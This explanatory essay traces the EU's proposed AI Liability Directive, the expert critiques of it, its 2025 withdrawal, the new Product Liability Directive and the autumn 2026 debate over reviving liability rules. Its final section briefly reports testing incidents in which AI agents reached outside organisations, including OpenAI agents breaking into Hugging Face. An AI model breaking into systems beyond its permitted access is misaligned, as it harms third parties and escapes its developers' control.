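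Another difficulty is that the customer must prove a defect, which in product liability means a lack of safety. A lawnmower that cuts someone's foot is clearly unsafe, but it is less clear what makes a credit score unsafe. Wendehorst noted that the draft AI Act aimed to protect fundamental rights without stating exactly which results a system had to avoid. She suggested treating failures of transparency, human oversight, accuracy or robustness as possible defects. She thought missing paperwork should only make it easier for the victim to prove the case. She expected this extension of product liability to be hard to design.

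Wagner's warning about unlimited liability for financial losses applies here too, but Chapter III guards against this by letting a customer claim only if the duty exists to prevent her type of loss. This condition resembles the German rule that Wagner thought might support a claim over a refused loan, so he and the ELI team may disagree less on this point than their general positions suggest.

### Why have special rules for AI?

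The European Law Institute team objected more broadly that the AI Liability Directive singled out AI. It asked why people harmed by AI should get a separate and extremely complex set of rules while those harmed by equally complex and opaque technology got no protection. It preferred a technology-neutral solution in the Product Liability Directive that would give everyone much the same help with proof.

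The team did not say which other technologies it had in mind, but Wendehorst's chapter has a good example, in which a smart watering system floods a house. The cause might be the system itself, a humidity sensor that the owner bought separately, or weather data from another company. The owner may find it almost impossible to prove which one failed, even if none of them used AI.

Koch and colleagues, however, had themselves described AI's increasing autonomy as one of its most disruptive features, and accepted that the features of new digital technologies could justify changes to liability law. Chapter III also covers fewer defendants than the AILD, which applied to users as well as producers. If everything had been moved into product law, people suing a careless bank or hospital would therefore have had to rely on national rules of proof.

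Wagner also preferred neutral rules. He observed that the ordinary law of negligence has dealt with everything from horse-drawn coaches to steam engines, and applies equally to AI. He considered the AILD highly complex and of very limited benefit to victims, so he questioned whether it was needed alongside the new PLD.

### Minimum or full harmonisation

The AILD would have set minimum rules on evidence and causation, and each country could have gone further in favour of victims. According to Wagner, a country could have made defendants disprove fault, or applied the presumption of a causal link to strict liability as well. It could presumably also have adopted Wendehorst's employee rule. National law would still have governed fault, recoverable losses and the amount of damages.

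This protected national systems, but it did little for businesses that wanted the same rules everywhere. A bank using the same scoring system in several countries could still be liable for a refused loan in one country but not in another.

The European Law Institute wanted full harmonisation, meaning that countries could be neither stricter nor more lenient than the EU rule. Under its draft, a producer that failed to correct a faulty scoring system would have faced the same conditions for liability in every member state, even for pure economic loss. The team had earlier advised against interfering with national rules on such losses. The draft would not have affected claims against the bank for its own negligence or for breach of contract, and countries could still have made operators strictly liable.

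Full harmonisation does not require a regulation, because a directive can forbid countries to depart from its rules. A regulation for AI alone could also clash with national law, as Wendehorst had warned.

Hacker was less worried about this. He called the Commission's approach "half-hearted" and wanted a single, fully harmonising regulation instead of two directives that he considered insufficiently coordinated. He and Wendehorst agreed that the EU should align its rules on AI safety and liability more closely. Her ELI team had also put its solution into one law, but that law covered products of every kind. A regulation on AI liability would have reduced the differences between countries but risked widening the differences between victims of AI and everyone else.

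## How the proposal was withdrawn and what remains

The AILD needed the approval of both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The Commission withdrew it before either had adopted a position.

### Waiting for the AI Act

The AILD took its definitions and many of its duties from the AI Act, so the Parliament suspended work on it until the Act was finished. The European Economic and Social Committee and the European Data Protection Supervisor both published opinions in 2023, but the negotiations did not progress.

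On 24 July 2024, Commission officials sent national delegations the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which updated the text to match the final AI Act. It changed "users" to "deployers" and adjusted references to the Act to follow its final numbering. The explanatory memorandum kept the plan to start by making claims easier to prove and consider strict liability later. It still gave as one reason that the AI products that might call for strict liability were "not yet widely available on the market".

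Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability* reports that the Parliament's research service wanted much bigger changes. In a study of 19 September 2024, it recommended that the directive also cover ordinary software and general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots. The study discussed a mixture of fault-based and strict liability, and recommended moving to a regulation on software liability. This would have partly met the ELI team's objection that the AILD singled out AI, because victims of conventional software would have had the same help.

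Progress in the Council was slow. Member states commented on the proposal, but their working party held only preliminary discussions. Stieffatre reports in *Timetable for AI liability directive coming into focus* that the file was on hold for part of Hungary's presidency in the second half of 2024. Poland, which took over in January 2025, wanted to continue.

Axel Voss, a German from the centre-right European People's Party, was in charge of the file in the Parliament. On 21 January 2025 his assistant published a timetable for a six-week consultation from 3 February, a draft report on 4 June and final votes in early 2026. The Legal Affairs Committee held a hearing on 30 January, which included a presentation of the research service's study.

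### The withdrawal

On 11 February 2025, eight days after Voss's consultation was due to open, the European Commission listed the AILD for withdrawal in its annual work programme, citing "no foreseeable agreement". EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, a notice on a private international law blog, adds that the Commission would consider whether to present a revised proposal or try another approach.

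This was a forecast, since the Parliament and the Council had not started negotiating with each other. It had some basis, as the Parliament's Internal Market Committee, which advised on the proposal, called the directive premature and unnecessary in May and recommended rejecting it. The formal notice of withdrawal appeared on 6 October 2025, after a Commission meeting on 16 July.

The Parliament could have challenged the decision at the EU's Court of Justice. Cristina Frattone predicted in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) that the Court would probably uphold the withdrawal unless the Commission failed to justify it adequately. On 3 December the Legal Affairs Committee voted overwhelmingly not to sue, but the size of the majority is weak evidence of how many members thought the AILD unnecessary. Bertuzzi reports in *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU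 lawmakers* (2025) that the centre-right's opposition was decisive, and that progressive members gave up the challenge to avoid harming their case in another lawsuit.

### Was existing law enough?

Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* describes a debate in the Internal Market Committee on 28 January 2025, two weeks before the Commission's announcement. Kosma Złotowski, the Polish conservative who was drafting the committee's opinion, wanted to see the full impact of the new PLD before adding more legislation. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, said that many stakeholders wanted the proposal withdrawn because there was "no known case" that existing law did not cover.

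Existing law covers nearly every case in the sense that some rule applies. Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the Legal Affairs Committee, imagines a time machine that is invented overnight and injures a user the next day. A judge could still apply the general rules on fault. But the results may be hard to predict and expensive to obtain, and the victim may get nothing. In many countries, this happens when a careful bank refuses a business owner a loan because of a wrong AI credit score.

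Wendehorst made her criticisms well before the withdrawal, and they partly support the directive's opponents. She doubted that victims of physical accidents faced as much difficulty as people feared, and she warned that a directive adding little to national law might not be worth having. Her ELI team also preferred to deal with problems of proof in the PLD. But the accountability gap she described is a counterexample to Hahn's claim, unless "covered" includes cases where the law denies any compensation.

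### Simplification and 27 national laws

Henna Virkkunen, the EU technology commissioner, defended the withdrawal before the Legal Affairs Committee on 9 April 2025. Kroet reports in *EU Tech Commissioner defends scrapping of AI Liability rules* that Virkkunen argued the EU should fully implement the AI Act and simplify its digital rules before proposing new ones. Voss replied that a true digital single market needed liability rules anyway. Consumer and civil society groups had written to Virkkunen that week, asking for new rules to fill "legal gaps".

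Bertolini did not think liability rules belonged in a campaign against red tape, because they apply only after someone has suffered harm, while the AI Act requires companies to act in advance. This slightly understates the burden, since the record-keeping that Wendehorst had expected from stricter liability rules would also take place before any harm.

Virkkunen also argued that a directive would not have produced uniform rules, because member states implement directives differently. She preferred regulations. She was right that the AILD would have left large differences, but withdrawing it did nothing to reduce them, so her argument better supports proposing a more uniform law.

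The withdrawal was also hard to reconcile with the Commission's July 2024 text, where it called a directive "the most suitable instrument". The Commission warned that without EU rules, businesses and victims would face "27 different liability regimes". It estimated that its approach would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market in 2025, largely by reducing fragmentation and legal uncertainty.

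Voss had made the same point in January, when he suggested that the EU could perhaps combine its 27 liability laws. He added that he would consider dropping the directive if it offered no added value to businesses, consumers or member states. The proposed AILD would not have combined those laws. Frattone observed that companies would still have needed experts in each country's law, so the withdrawal hurt victims more than businesses.

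Like Voss, Wendehorst's ELI team wanted common rules, and like Virkkunen, it was dissatisfied with minimum standards. But Wendehorst had warned against a regulation for AI alone.

### The Parliament's study of July 2025

Bertolini's study came out on 24 July 2025, after the Commission had announced the withdrawal but before it was final. He opposed leaving the matter to member states, because each would develop its own rules and later find them hard to give up. Germany already had a law on automated driving, and Italy was considering a bill on AI.

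Yet he thought adopting the AILD unchanged would be even worse, because it would leave the same fragmentation in place and make it harder to pass a better EU law later. He also considered the AILD's presumption of a causal link too narrow, because the victim still had to prove that the AI system's output caused the damage.

Bertolini illustrates the difficulty with a man who has lost both arms, drives with an AI-controlled prosthesis, and dies when his car leaves the road. He may have made a mistake, the prosthesis may have misread his nerve signals, or someone may have maintained it badly. His family would have to establish what the prosthesis did before the AILD's presumption could help them.

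Bertolini recommended strict liability for high-risk AI. A single operator, the business that controls the system and benefits from it, would compensate the victim and could then recover the money from others in the supply chain. His second choice was a special fault-based rule for the same systems.

He and Wendehorst agreed that help with proof was not enough. But he overstated the expert consensus in favour of strict liability by calling it "absolute". Wagner had strongly opposed strict liability for operators, and Wendehorst wanted it only in limited cases.

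His proposal would not limit the types of loss that victims can recover, so it could cover the borrower who was refused a loan. It would then have to distinguish her from applicants whom the bank was right to refuse, as Wendehorst's employee rule does.

### Was it American pressure?

The Commission announced the withdrawal just after the AI Action Summit in Paris, where US Vice President JD Vance criticised the EU's regulation of AI. Frattone thought American opposition might have influenced the decision. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the Parliament, urged the Commission in October 2026 to "stop scrapping rules to please" President Trump.

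This explanation rests on the timing and a political opponent's accusation. Frattone herself noted that the proposal's prospects were already poor before the summit. Złotowski had announced he would reject it, and MLex's *Timeline of EU’s AI Liability Directive takes shape* had described it as "languishing in the Council". Opposition within Europe is enough to explain the withdrawal, though American pressure may have made the decision easier.

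### What the new Product Liability Directive gives victims

The EU adopted the new PLD in October 2024, and it applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive.

The new PLD expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Its Article 9 lets courts order disclosure of evidence once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible. This rule applies to all products, whereas the AILD would have offered disclosure only for high-risk AI.

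Article 10 keeps the 2022 proposal's presumptions for obvious malfunctions and for damage typical of a defect. Claimants who still face excessive difficulties after seeking disclosure can rely on a further presumption of the defect, the causal link or both, if they show that what they are trying to prove is likely.

Bertolini criticised the last of these for leaving too much to individual judges. One court might hold a producer liable on little more than proof of damage, while another might reject the same claim. Wendehorst's ELI team had raised a similar concern about the draft. Bertolini also pointed out that courts in many countries already used such presumptions under the old PLD, with disappointing results. He cited data from a 2018 evaluation showing that claimants relied on national contract or tort law instead in 20% of cases where the directive could have applied.

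The new PLD still requires a defect, meaning a lack of safety. In Bertolini's example, an MRI scanner that short-circuits and injures a patient is clearly defective. But if diagnostic software overlooks a lesion on the scan, he thinks the problem is poor performance, and a court would have to stretch the definition of a defect to hold the producer liable. Producers can also escape liability for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time.

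Wendehorst praises the new PLD as a successful modernisation, which seems fair in the case of the woman knocked over by a cleaning robot. She can sue the manufacturer over faulty software, ask for its records and rely on the robot's obvious malfunction. If she sues the cleaning company instead, she has to use national law.

The new PLD helps the refused borrower much less. It now treats the scoring software as a product, but it compensates only for personal injury, damage to private property and loss of data. It does not cover purely financial loss or infringements of personality rights, so she has no claim against the producer and cannot use the rules on disclosure and presumptions. She cannot use the directive against the bank either, because the bank only uses the software to provide a service.

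She therefore depends on national law, including its rules on evidence, which do not always help her. Frattone's Verfassungsblog article mentions a 2014 judgment in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice protected a company's credit scoring formula as a trade secret. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation and a right to complain to the authorities, but neither entitles them to damages.

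The AILD would have helped her only if the bank had been careless, though perhaps in more cases than its text suggested. Frattone thought courts could have read the exclusion for AI advice narrowly, drawing on a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice about Schufa, a German credit agency. If a score had largely determined the loan officer's decision, a court might have concluded that the human assessment was not the real cause of the harm.

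### The revival debate of autumn 2026

Interest in AI liability returned after several incidents in which AI agents reached external organisations during testing. In one, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the incidents with Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit working on AI governance. Uuk named Voss, van Sparrentak and the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei among the members of the Parliament who saw gaps in the law. Virkkunen maintained that the AI Act was enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents.

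These incidents differ from the cases Wendehorst discussed. The new PLD covers products that have reached the market, so it may not apply to a model its developer is still testing. The AILD might have helped a hacked company link the developer's carelessness to the agent's actions. But it would probably not have given the company access to the developer's records, since a general-purpose agent is not automatically a high-risk system. The research service's proposal to include general-purpose AI would have been more useful here.

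The Parliament debated the global governance of AI on 22 October 2026, and the parties supporting Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split over liability. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese social democrat, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the directive back. Van Sparrentak wanted a liability law that also covered testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provided a full set of rules and accused the left of living on a different planet. Voss, also from the centre-right, proposed an international inspection system that would include liability requirements.

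Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended the Commission, saying it had supported the directive but had met "a big reluctance by the Council" and had not expected an agreement soon. He added that the AI Act and the new PLD already covered certain aspects of liability.

Benifei answered that fines under the AI Act can punish a company without compensating anyone. Wendehorst made a similar point in 2022 when she said that the draft Act gave no rights to the people affected. Van Sparrentak's best-known argument was less precise. She said that when a phone charger explodes, nobody calls it innovative and the manufacturer has to pay. The new PLD already treats defective software much like a defective charger when it injures someone. The harder cases are financial losses, discrimination and mistakes by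 AI that a business uses with proper care.

Even some opponents of the AILD have kept returning to the subject. On 10 November Hahn's liberal group, Renew Europe, published *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026), about its seminar on gaps in EU law. A child injured by a chatbot may have a better chance under the new PLD than the refused borrower, because the directive covers personal injury.
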